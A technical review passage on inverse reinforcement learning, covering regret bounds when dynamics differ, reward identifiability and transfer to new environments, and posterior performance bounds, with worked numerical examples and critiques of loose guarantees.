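If the demonstrator is soft-optimal instead of optimal, Viano and colleagues' bound has an extra term proportional to √ε_T/(1−γ)³, which makes it far weaker. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and ε_T = 0.0056, the extra term is about 218, while values can range only from −10 to 10.

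### Is the bound tight?

Viano and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent starts in a state with reward 0, moves to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1, and stays there forever. The action "try" always reaches the good state in the learner's environment but fails 10% of the time in the demonstrator's. The action "give up" leads to the bad state in both.

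The demonstrator always tries, but by chance it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. To match this occupancy, the learner has to give up on purpose 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its value is 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8.

In this example, ε_T is 0.2, so the bound is 18, which is ten times the actual loss and as large as the whole range of values, from −9 to 9. Viano and colleagues nevertheless call their bound tight based on this example. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to ε_T. Because the dynamics differ at only one step, it doesn't show that the loss can grow with the square of the effective horizon.

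A small change to the example makes the loss nearly equal to the bound. Suppose the agent starts in the good state and must try at every step to stay there. Trying always works for the learner but fails with probability 0.001 for the demonstrator. The learner matches the demonstrator by giving up with probability 0.001 at every step. With γ = 0.9, it loses 0.178, and the bound is 0.180. The bound becomes loose again when the failure probabilities differ more. If trying fails 10% of the time for the demonstrator, the loss is 9.5 and the bound is 18.

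### When no policy can match

The theorem also assumes that some policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy under the learner's dynamics. Let ρ(s) be the demonstrator's share of discounted time in state s, and let P₀ be the distribution over starting states. A matching policy π has to satisfy, for every state s,

ρ(s) = (1−γ)P₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) π(a′|s′) T_L(s|s′, a′)

Here, T_L(s|s′, a′) is the learner's probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′, and the sum is over all s′ and a′. The action probabilities in each state must also add up to 1. These conditions are linear equations in the unknown action probabilities. Viano and colleagues state that a matching policy exists if and only if the equations have a solution, and that one can check whether they do by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

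This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the solution may contain negative probabilities. Suppose the two environments in the three-state example are swapped, so that trying always works for the demonstrator but fails 10% of the time for the learner. The demonstrator always reaches the good state. The equations have a solution, but it requires the learner to try with probability 1.11 and give up with probability −0.11, which no policy can do. The closest the learner can get is to try every time, which is also its best policy, so the failure to match does no harm here.

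### How accurate must a simulator be?

Viano and colleagues suggest using the theorem to set a target for simulators. Suppose a developer builds a simulator of the demonstrator's environment and trains a policy inside it to match the demonstrations. To keep the loss below L, it is enough that

ε_T ≤ L(1−γ)²/(γ|R|max)

The theorem bounds this loss in the simulator, but the same bound holds in the real environment. The matching policy has the same value in the simulator as the demonstrator has in the real environment. In the real environment, the policy therefore falls short of the demonstrator by at most the simulator's error in evaluating that policy, and the simulation lemma gives the same bound on this error.

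The table shows the requirement for rewards between −1 and 1 and a loss of at most 5% of the largest possible value.

| Discount factor | Largest allowed loss | Largest dynamics error ε_T | Probability misplaced per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.28% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.00051 | 0.025% |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0025% |

If the allowed loss stays the same share of the largest value, the simulator has to be about ten times as accurate each time the effective horizon grows tenfold. When the developer estimates the transition probabilities by counting outcomes, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 100 times as much data. Under Lobel and Parr's tight bound, ε_T can be only about 3% larger.

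### Training against an opponent

To stop the learner from copying the results of bad luck, Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training. At each step, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability α; otherwise, the opponent chooses the worst available action. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the combined behaviour matches the demonstrator's occupancy, then keeps only the learner's policy. Setting α = 1 gives the standard method.

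In the original three-state example, setting α to 0.9 reduces the loss from 1.8 to zero. The opponent gives up 10% of the time, which accounts for all of the demonstrator's failures, so the learner's own policy is to try every time. With α = 0.95, the opponent accounts for only half of the failures, and the loss is about 0.95.

This method has a weaker general guarantee than the standard method because its bound includes an extra term, 2(1−α)|R|max/(1−γ)². In the example with α = 0.9, the bound rises from 18 to 38, although the actual loss is zero. The case for the method therefore depends on examples and experiments.

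Viano and colleagues tested the robust method on four grid worlds and on ObjectWorld, a grid in which the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. At each step, the agent could land on a random square, with a probability of 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and 0 to 10% for the learner. As the demonstrator's noise increased, the standard method got steadily worse, while the robust method's performance stayed much closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward. The robust method also did better than the standard one in a test with continuous states and actions.

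The robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment had little noise, because the opponent then accounts for failures that never happened. The main comparison also used the best-performing of four values of α, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward could not identify. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1−α to half the estimated distance between the two environments, which requires at least a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics.

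### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

A learner may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour even with unlimited data. For example, a humanoid robot has different joints from a person, and a self-driving car may not recognise a hand gesture that a human driver would understand. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, analyse learners whose policy class (the set of policies they can carry out) does not include the demonstrator's policy.

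When a learner copies demonstrated actions, its mistakes can compound. If it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and each mistake loses one unit of reward, the expected loss is 0.1. But a mistake may lead to a state that the demonstrations never covered, where the learner keeps losing one unit per step until the end. The expected loss is then about 5, and it grows with the square of the number of steps.

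A learner that practises in the environment can discover which mistakes are serious, but the practice may take too long. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Zeyu Jia and colleagues about a family of problems with H steps and about 2ᴴ states. To find a nearly optimal policy in these problems, an algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as 2ᴴ, even if it can ask for the demonstrator's exact action values. The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe a method that needs few demonstrations but must compare every pair of policies.

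The practical guarantee relies on the assumption that the policy class is flexible enough to make nearly the best improvements. For any policy in the class and any candidate reward, one can improve the policy by choosing the best action in each state, or by choosing the best replacement within the class. The policy completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference between these two improvements over all such policies and rewards, with each improvement averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. It can be zero even if the learner never copies the demonstrator's actions. For example, if the demonstrator opens a door with the left hand, a robot without a left hand could use its right, as long as no candidate reward is higher for using the left.

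Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward that separates the learner from the demonstrator and improving the policy under that reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and unlimited demonstrations, the average value of its policies falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|𝓡|/n)

Here, ε is the error of the policy optimiser, |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. The bound grows only linearly with H if ε_Π stays constant, ε is at most of order 1/H and there are enough rounds.

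A bound that grows linearly in H can still be useless, because the largest possible value is also H. With H = 100 and ε = 1/H, the second term alone is 100. If ε_Π is 0.05, ε is 0.0005, and there are 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 5 and 2.6, so the learner loses at most 12.6 out of 100. More training reduces the last two terms but not the first. In the worst case, ε_Π can be as large as H, which makes the first term quadratic in H too.

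Starting some practice runs in states from the demonstrations lets a learner work on the end of a task before it can get there by itself, but this wastes effort if the learner could never reach those states. GUITAR can also start runs from states in other data, such as weaker demonstrations by a similar robot. According to the analysis, these data help most when they have a low coverage ratio for the best policy the learner can carry out.

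Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route. Of the methods that practised in the environment, only GUITAR solved the maze. It started from states on a route the learner could follow, while the methods that failed started from the demonstrator's states or the normal starting point. In other tests, where the learner's limbs differed from the demonstrator's in length and joint range, GUITAR learned faster than a method that always started from the beginning. In all these tests, the extra data came from the best policy available to the learner, a policy that a developer would not normally have.

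The completeness condition also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake. On a narrow path along a cliff, one wrong step ends the task for both the demonstrator and the learner. The learner may have a good action available in every state on the path, so ε_Π can be small, but an imperfectly trained policy that occasionally slips still loses all the remaining reward when it does.

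## What happens when an inferred reward is used under different dynamics?

A learner that only copies a demonstrator cannot adapt when the same actions start to have different results. An inferred reward can help, because an agent can optimise it again under the new dynamics. But behaviour in one environment only partly determines the reward, and errors in the undetermined part have no effect until the dynamics change. Demonstrations in a second environment can remove this ambiguity if the two environments differ enough. If they are nearly alike, a small error in the fitted behaviour can still produce a large error in the reward.

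### A reward for turning or for arriving

Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left or right. In the first environment, left leads to town X, right leads to town Y, and the journey ends in either town. The reward is 1 for being in X and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9, since the reward comes one step later. Given only the driver's turns, an algorithm might instead infer a reward that gives 0.9 for turning left and nothing for being in X.

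| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Being in X | 1 | 0 |
| Being in Y | 0 | 0 |
| Value of left and right, first environment | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Value of left and right, destinations swapped | 0, 0.9 | 0.9, 0 |

A soft-optimal driver with α = 1 turns left 71% of the time under either reward, so it is impossible to tell which reward is the true one from demonstrations at this junction, however many there are. In the second environment, a new road layout swaps the destinations. Turning right now earns the higher true reward, but an agent that optimises the inferred reward still turns left and loses 0.9. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 in the first environment and 1, its maximum, in the second.

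The rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 1 at X and 0 elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping accounts for everything a soft-optimal demonstrator leaves open in a given environment. For any policy π that takes every action sometimes, one can choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then explains the policy and gives the states those soft values:

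R(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The policy shows which actions are better in each state, but not how good it is to be in that state. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 80 independent numbers and leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the reward. One of these is a constant added to every reward, which never changes the soft-optimal policy in this setting. The other 19 can change the policy when the dynamics are different.

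### How the new dynamics expose the error

Let Φ be the potential that separates the inferred reward from the true one, and let P₁ and P₂ be the old and new transition probabilities. Under the new dynamics, the inferred reward equals the true reward, plus harmless shaping, plus the term

γ Σ [P₁(s′|s, a) − P₂(s′|s, a)] Φ(s′)

This term is zero when the dynamics stay the same. Otherwise its size is at most γε_T/2 times the range of Φ (its largest value minus its smallest), where ε_T is the L1 distance between the old and new dynamics. The ordinary regret bound then gives

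regret ≤ γε_T × (range of Φ)/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, ε_T = 0.02 and a range of 1, the regret is at most 0.18, so a small change in the dynamics causes little regret if Φ is small. But the demonstrations don't bound Φ, so any bound must come from assumptions about the reward.

Skalse and Abate's results on wrong dynamics concern an algorithm that has the wrong model of the demonstrator's environment. In the junction example, the algorithm can know both environments perfectly and still infer a reward that fails in the second. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this problem is general. The demonstrations must identify the reward up to a constant to guarantee that every reward that fits them gives the right soft-optimal policy under all slightly different dynamics. This requirement holds however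 small the differences are. Demonstrations from a single environment with more than one state never meet it if the algorithm allows every possible reward.

Restricting the candidate rewards can help. If the reward may depend only on the state, the algorithm cannot reward the action of turning left, so it has to assign the reward to X. For rewards built from known features, the paper gives a test on the features and the dynamics. Roughly, the test requires that no weighted sum of the features has the form of a shaping term.

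Limits on the demonstrator's behaviour create a further ambiguity. In one example from the paper, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and a safety rule allows the second action at most 75% of the time. Without the rule, a soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 would choose it 88% of the time. From the 75% rate, an algorithm that ignores the rule infers a reward difference of only ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the rule no longer applies in the new environment, an agent trained on this reward will choose the second action too rarely.

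### Demonstrations in two environments

Let Δ be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and Γ the reward for being in X minus the reward for being in Y. The driver's behaviour in the first environment implies that Δ + 0.9Γ = 0.9. If the same driver also demonstrates with the destinations swapped, that behaviour implies that Δ − 0.9Γ = −0.9. Only Δ = 0 and Γ = 1 satisfy both equations, so the driver's reward must depend on the town rather than the turn.

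Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. An impatient driver with γ = 0.5 would value turning left at 0.5 under the true reward but still at 0.9 under the inferred one.

Even demonstrations from both junctions do not show whether being in a town is better than being at the junction, because every turn takes the driver from the junction to a town. This would matter in a third environment where a wrong turn led back to the junction. Cao and colleagues show that two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both environments.

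That result assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. With finite data, it matters how different the environments are. Suppose that in the second environment each turn leads to the wrong town only 5% of the time, instead of always. The advantage of turning left is then 0.81, compared with 0.9 in the first environment. If the algorithm estimates these advantages as 0.86 and 0.85, so that each is off by 0.05, it infers

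Γ = (0.85 − 0.86)/0.09 ≈ −0.11

The algorithm now infers that Y is slightly better than X and that the driver likes turning left. When the destinations swap completely, the agent chooses wrongly. If the demonstrations had come from the fully swapped junction, errors of the same size would have given Γ ≈ 0.94, and the agent would have chosen correctly.

### Measuring how different two environments are

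*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a more extreme example with two states, one of which gives a reward. Actions don't affect the next state in the first environment and barely affect it in the second. The demonstrators in both environments therefore behave almost randomly, and the opposite of the true reward explains their behavior nearly perfectly. Yet the two environments pass the yes-or-no test for identification, however small the effect of actions is in the second.

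The paper therefore measures the difference by principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. Treating a reward as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair, the changes that are invisible in an environment form a subspace. The subspaces of any two environments share the direction that adds a constant, so the first principal angle between them is always zero. The second angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between the remaining directions of the two subspaces. If θ₂ is zero, some other change is invisible in both environments. If it is small, some other change is invisible in one environment and almost invisible in the other.

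Suppose each demonstrator's regret under the inferred reward is at most ε̂. The agent's regret under the true reward, in an environment with any dynamics, is then at most

ε̂/(c × sin²(θ₂/2))

where c depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes this bound four times as large. In a windy grid world where the two demonstrators faced wind from different directions, stronger wind increased θ₂, and the inferred rewards transferred better to new conditions.

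The constant makes the guarantee very weak. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's explicit formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶, even at the largest possible angle. The guarantee weakens further as the demonstrator becomes less random. The paper notes that these constants are worst-case and leaves open whether they can be improved.

A second theorem covers a single demonstrator. Its bound depends on the largest principal angle between the demonstrator's environment and the new one, so the reward transfers if the two are similar enough. The sine of that angle is at most γ/(1−γ) × √(states/actions) times the spectral norm of the change in the transition matrix. With γ = 0.99, 20 states and 5 actions, the multiplier is 198. Since a sine is never more than 1, the inequality is informative only when the norm of the change is below about 0.005.

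### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

When demonstrations are expensive but environments are easy to change, a developer can choose the environment in which the demonstrator performs the task. For example, changing an object's weight or friction costs a robotics lab less than hiring a skilled operator. Villin and colleagues give a rule for choosing from a fixed set of dynamics when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

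Their measure of information is the curvature of the optimal value V as a function of the reward, where V is the highest achievable total of reward and entropy bonus. When the curvature is high in some direction, changing the reward in that direction changes the soft-optimal policy strongly, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that component of the reward. When the curvature is zero, the policy does not change.

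At the original junction with α = 1, raising Δ by 0.9 and lowering Γ by 1 leaves the advantage of turning left unchanged, so the curvature is zero. With the destinations swapped, the same change alters the advantage by 1.8, and the curvature is 1.8² × 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.67. The swapped junction therefore provides information about this change that the original junction does not.

Let H_k be the total curvature from k rounds of demonstrations, and H_P the curvature in an environment P, both measured at the true reward. The information gain g_k(P) is the largest ratio of H_P to H_k over all directions. Suppose there have been 50 rounds at the original junction and two at the swapped one. The gain is then 1/50 for the original junction and 1/2 for the swapped one, so the next demonstration should come from the swapped junction.

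The same ratio bounds the regret in P. If u is the error in the estimated reward weights, the argument has three steps:

1. Near the true reward, the regret in P is at most uᵀH_P u, because soft-optimal regret is quadratic in the reward error.
2. By the definition of the gain, uᵀH_P u is at most g_k(P) × uᵀH_k u.
3. With high probability, uᵀH_k u is at most a confidence limit β², which shrinks with the number of demonstrations per round, m, apart from a logarithmic factor.

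The regret is therefore at most g_k(P)β². The limit is about 40d⋆/m times a logarithm. The effective dimension d⋆ is the number of directions that the available dynamics can identify, adjusted for noise in the demonstrations.

If the learner always chooses the environment with the largest estimated gain, every gain shrinks at a rate of about 1/n over n rounds. The worst regret over the available environments is then Õ(1/n), or 1/n up to logarithmic factors, for fixed m. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. If the learner instead cycles through all of them, the corresponding bound is proportional to their number, because many of the demonstrations may be redundant.

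These guarantees apply only after a warm-up in which the learner cycles through the set until its estimate is reliable. The condition for ending the warm-up is so cautious that, in the experiments' settings (100-step tasks and α = 0.05), meeting it would take more than ten million single-demonstration rounds. The experiments used 100 rounds, so the theorem does not explain their results.

### New dynamics and imperfect demonstrators

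If the agent later faces dynamics outside the available set, the bound has a second term, proportional to g⊥(P)B². B is the largest allowed length of the reward weights, and g⊥(P) is the new environment's curvature in directions that the learner cannot identify from any of the available environments. This term does not shrink with more demonstrations. For example, if only the original junction is available, the learner can never find out whether the driver values the turn or the town, because that requires at least one environment that separates them.

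Villin and colleagues also allow the demonstrator to be slightly mistaken about the goal, or to have a different α from the one the learner assumes. The regret bound then grows by an amount proportional to the demonstrator's worst regret in the available set, and more demonstrations do not remove this increase. If α is wrong, that worst regret is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in α.

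However, the same mistaken reward must explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A driver who understands the goal but misjudges how a new car brakes would generally not meet this condition. The mistaken weights must also be very close to the true ones. With the experiments' settings, the theorem allows an error of only about 0.000005 in the identifiable directions, while the full weight vector may have a length of up to 1.

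### What the experiments found

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and simulated demonstrators that were exactly soft-optimal. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In a uniformly diverse set, all pairs of environments are about equally different, while an arbitrarily diverse set mixes similar environments with ones unlike the rest.

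| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method (environment design) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferring a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when some were much more informative than others, and made no difference when all ten revealed the same information. With demonstrations from only one environment, re-optimising the inferred reward under the new dynamics did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions (last two rows), which weakens the usual case for inferring rewards.

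Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most on a set of 100 small mazes with up to three goals. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the squares it can reach.

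Choosing the whole sequence of mazes in advance did worse than cycling, so the advantage depended on updating the choice as demonstrations arrived. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and each update required finding the optimal policy in many of them.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

A developer often has to estimate the dynamics of both environments from data as well. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for this case. The plug-in method infers a reward in the source environment, where the demonstrator acted, then uses it in the target environment as if it were exact. The joint method solves the source and target problems at the same time.

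Both methods need an extra assumption to choose among the rewards that explain the demonstrations. The developer supplies it by specifying the average reward that a reference policy, such as one that always gives a patient no treatment, receives in each state. If the developer specifies these averages wrongly, more data cannot correct the error. At the junction, a developer who set the rewards for turning right and for being in either town to zero would get exactly the reward function that rewards turning left.

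The methods differ in how they handle errors left over from solving the source problem. As an analogy, suppose the source problem is the equation x = 1 + 0.9x, whose solution is 10, and the target problem needs x. A numerical solver stops at 9.5, where the right-hand side is 9.55, leaving a residual of 0.05. The plug-in method uses 9.5 and passes on the whole error of 0.5. The joint method in effect multiplies the residual by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and adds the resulting 0.5 to 9.5 to get 10.

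Hao and colleagues prove that, in the full problem, the plug-in method's error in the target values contains a term proportional to the source residual. In the joint method this first-order term cancels, leaving only smaller terms involving products of errors. Solving the estimated source problem exactly would also remove the term from the plug-in method.

Neither method removes errors in the estimated dynamics. If the value estimated from the data is 0.89 instead of 0.9 in the equation, the joint method returns 9.09. The joint method solves a larger problem, so it won't necessarily do better on every dataset.

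To bound the regret, let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated action values on the target data. Then

regret ≤ B√(|A|κ)/((1−γ)α√p_min) × e

where B is the largest action value, |A| is the number of actions, κ is the coverage ratio of the best target policy on the target data, and p_min is the smallest probability that this policy gives to any action. With B = 10, eight actions, κ = 10, γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and p_min = 0.001, the factor in front of e is about 570,000. The bound on e² shrinks only as the square root of the number of samples, so halving the regret bound takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

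For the joint method, the source data must also cover the states and actions that the best target policy and the reference policy visit. The plug-in bound requires the source data to cover the target data, and it also requires a further coverage condition on the target side. If the new dynamics take the agent to states the demonstrator never visited, neither bound limits the loss.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, each 20 steps long, and varied the entropy weight α in the target problem.

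| Target α | Squared value error, plug-in | Squared value error, joint | Regret, plug-in | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method cut the squared error in the state values by 87–92%, but cut the regret by only 1–4%. Most of the plug-in method's errors affected the estimated value of the chosen treatments without changing the choice much. The joint method would be far more useful to a hospital for predicting how well a policy would work than for choosing one. The advantage was largest when source data were scarce.

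### Pooling demonstrators with different rewards

A developer may have many demonstrators, each of whom visits only a few states. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the example of commuters who value speed, cost and crowding differently. A planner who wants to close a train line needs to predict how each commuter will travel afterwards, perhaps on routes that some have never used.

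Their method assumes that all the demonstrators' action preferences are combinations of a few shared patterns. It fits these preferences as logits, the logarithms of each action's probability relative to a reference action. Once a reference policy fixes the free part of the reward, each demonstrator's reward is a linear function of its log-probabilities plus a known term. The value of a policy is in turn a linear function of the reward. The analysis can therefore follow an error in the fitted behaviour all the way to an error in value. With high probability, for every demonstrator and every candidate policy π at once,

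|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ C × ε_n/(1−γ) × ‖Lᵀρ_π‖₂

Here ε_n bounds the total error in the fitted logits, L is the linear part of the map from log-probabilities to rewards, ρ_π is the occupancy of policy π in the target environment, and C depends on the number of actions and the largest allowed logit. The values include the entropy bonus. The regret of the policy that looks best is at most the sum of its own error bound and the error bound of the truly best policy.

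If the developer knows both sets of dynamics, as the theorem assumes, they can calculate the last factor for each policy in advance and see which policies are most sensitive to errors in the fitted behaviour.

The logit error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n divided by a coverage constant, where n is the total number of observations. This constant can be positive even if some commuters never visit some stations, but the commuters who visit each station must have preferences varied enough to reveal all the shared patterns. For example, a thousand visits by people who care only about speed would not show how anyone there weighs cost.

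In a simulated recommender system, Tran and colleagues reduced how often each user's favourite genre appeared, which pushed the new policies into states the users had rarely visited. For every additional 10% of time in unvisited states, the normalised return of two methods that treat each user separately fell by about 17 percentage points. The pooled method's return did not fall significantly. The simulated users' rewards came from four hidden preferences, which suits the pooled method because it looks for shared patterns. The experiments recovered the rewards with a faster approximation, and the theorem does not cover the error this adds.

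## How can the loss be bounded or limited before a policy is used?

Before using a policy, a developer knows the learned reward but not the true one, so any bound on the loss must come from an assumption about the reward error, trusted labels, or a probability distribution over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Labels can measure one policy's value precisely without showing whether a better policy exists. A distribution over rewards can bound the regret after a few demonstrations, but the bound may be far too low if the demonstrator model is wrong. The developer can also train a more cautious policy, which usually has a somewhat lower value if the learned reward was right.

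### Assuming a limit on the reward error

If no reward is off by more than ε_R, the general regret bound is 2ε_R/(1−γ). For a specific policy π, a developer can often do better by comparing it with each alternative π′. With correct dynamics, the value lost by using π instead of π′ is at most

J_R̂(π′) − J_R̂(π) + ε_R/(1−γ) × Σ |d_π′(s, a) − d_π(s, a)|

The largest value of this expression over all alternatives is the largest possible regret. The sum is 2 for policies that never visit the same state and action, which gives the general bound. If two policies share 90% of their occupancy, the sum is 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and ε_R = 0.03, the reward error can then distort the comparison by up to 0.06 instead of 0.6. For route B in the original two-route example, the largest possible regret is −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, which equals the agent's actual loss.

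This calculation needs no data, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed ε_R.

### Labelling what the policy does

Trusted labels can replace the assumption. The developer runs the policy, stops after each step with probability 1−γ, and labels the last state and action with the true reward. Each run gives one sample from the policy's own occupancy, so the coverage ratio is 1.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 1,000 labels determine the policy's value to within 0.43 with 95% confidence. If the developer also knows that R̂ is never off by more than 0.03, averaging the differences between R̂ and the labels determines the value to within 0.026 with the same 1,000 labels, because the differences vary far less than the rewards.

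However, as the two routes showed, bounding a policy's regret requires evidence about the alternative policies as well as an accurate estimate of the policy's own value.

*Ask to Learn* studies how to collect that evidence when the learner has a fixed dataset and can query a simulator. The learner chooses the state and time to ask about, but a collaborator with a fixed policy chooses the action. In a medical application, the collaborator might be a model of how physicians choose treatments. If the collaborator never selects some treatment, queries will reveal nothing more about it, and the existing data may be too thin to certify any policy as near-optimal. When certification is possible, the paper's algorithm focuses its queries on policy comparisons that the data have not yet settled. In the experiments, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread them evenly or by coverage.

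### Bounding regret from demonstrations

When the only evidence is a set of demonstrations, many rewards may explain them. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much a policy would lose under each of the plausible ones. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with absolute weights that add up to 1. The method has four steps:

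1. Sample N rewards from the posterior, the distribution that combines the prior probability of each reward with the probability of the demonstrations under it. The demonstrator model is Boltzmann rationality with an assumed β. A Markov chain supplies the samples by moving at random among candidate rewards and spending more time at the probable ones.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and compute how much value the tested policy loses compared with it.
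3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position Nq + z√(Nq(1−q)) − ½, rounded up. Here q is the chosen quantile, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the method reports the 961st smallest loss. The 950th would be the simple estimate of the quantile, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of the posterior probability belongs to rewards under which the policy loses no more than the reported amount. The formula treats the samples as independent, but successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so the real confidence may be lower.

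Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, using optimal demonstrations and γ = 0.9. The policies came from a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the actual loss on average, and how often it held. The bound in the last row comes from inverting Syed and Schapire's guarantee on the number of demonstrations.

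| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Held in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% of tests |
| Posterior, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

The rewards of any two squares here differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10, and every figure in the last row is uninformative. The guarantee in that row would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95% quantile's result with one demonstration.

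A driving experiment compared the posterior bound with a worst-case bound, which is the largest difference between the policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's. The only evidence was one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided other cars and changed lanes at random.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
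| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and the worst possible reward might depend only on lanes. The posterior gives little weight to such a reward because a reward based only on lanes would not explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

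### When the demonstrator model is wrong

The 95% confidence covers only error from finite sampling, so the bound can still fail if the posterior is wrong. Brown and Niekum repeated the grid experiment with a demonstrator that took a random action 20% of the time. With an assumed β of up to 10, the bounds were highly reliable and still tighter than the feature bound. With β = 50, they were often below the actual loss because the algorithm treated random mistakes as deliberate choices.

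Suppose that, in the two-route example, every value difference between −1 and 1 is equally likely before any demonstration. A demonstrator with β = 1 chooses once and mistakenly takes route B, which happens 38% of the time. A developer who assumes β = 50 calculates a 1.4% chance that A is better. The 95% quantile of the loss from taking B is therefore zero, and the bound fails because the actual loss is 0.5. With the correct β, the chance that A is better is 38% and the quantile is 0.83, which is above the actual loss, so the bound holds.

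More demonstrations don't solve the problem, because a wrong β still rescales the inferred reward. With enough of them, the developer who assumes β = 50 estimates the value difference as 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the bound on the loss from taking B approaches about 0.01. Brown and Niekum fix the total weight, which prevents this rescaling, but a wrong β can still distort the proportions between the weights.

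### From preference data to a value bound

The June 2026 paper *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* also bounds the value error when a reward is learned from people's comparisons of runs in which part of the state is hidden. An error in the dynamics model distorts the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. These beliefs determine the features the learner attributes to each run, so the fitted reward weights are wrong too. The belief error stays bounded over time if the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly enough and the observations are noisy enough.

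Suppose that the weight vector has length at most W and the feature vector has length at most L. For a fixed policy, the paper's value bound is

|J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ L/((1−γ)√ζ) × (sampling error + belief error + 2W√ζ)

where ζ is a small constant that the analysis adds to the data's covariance matrix to make it invertible. The sampling error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The belief error does not, since more comparisons do nothing to correct the dynamics model.

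This bound is never informative. Its last term multiplies out to 2LW/(1−γ). The rewards from two weight vectors of length at most W differ by at most 2LW, so the value error cannot exceed 2LW/(1−γ) even if the learner has no data.

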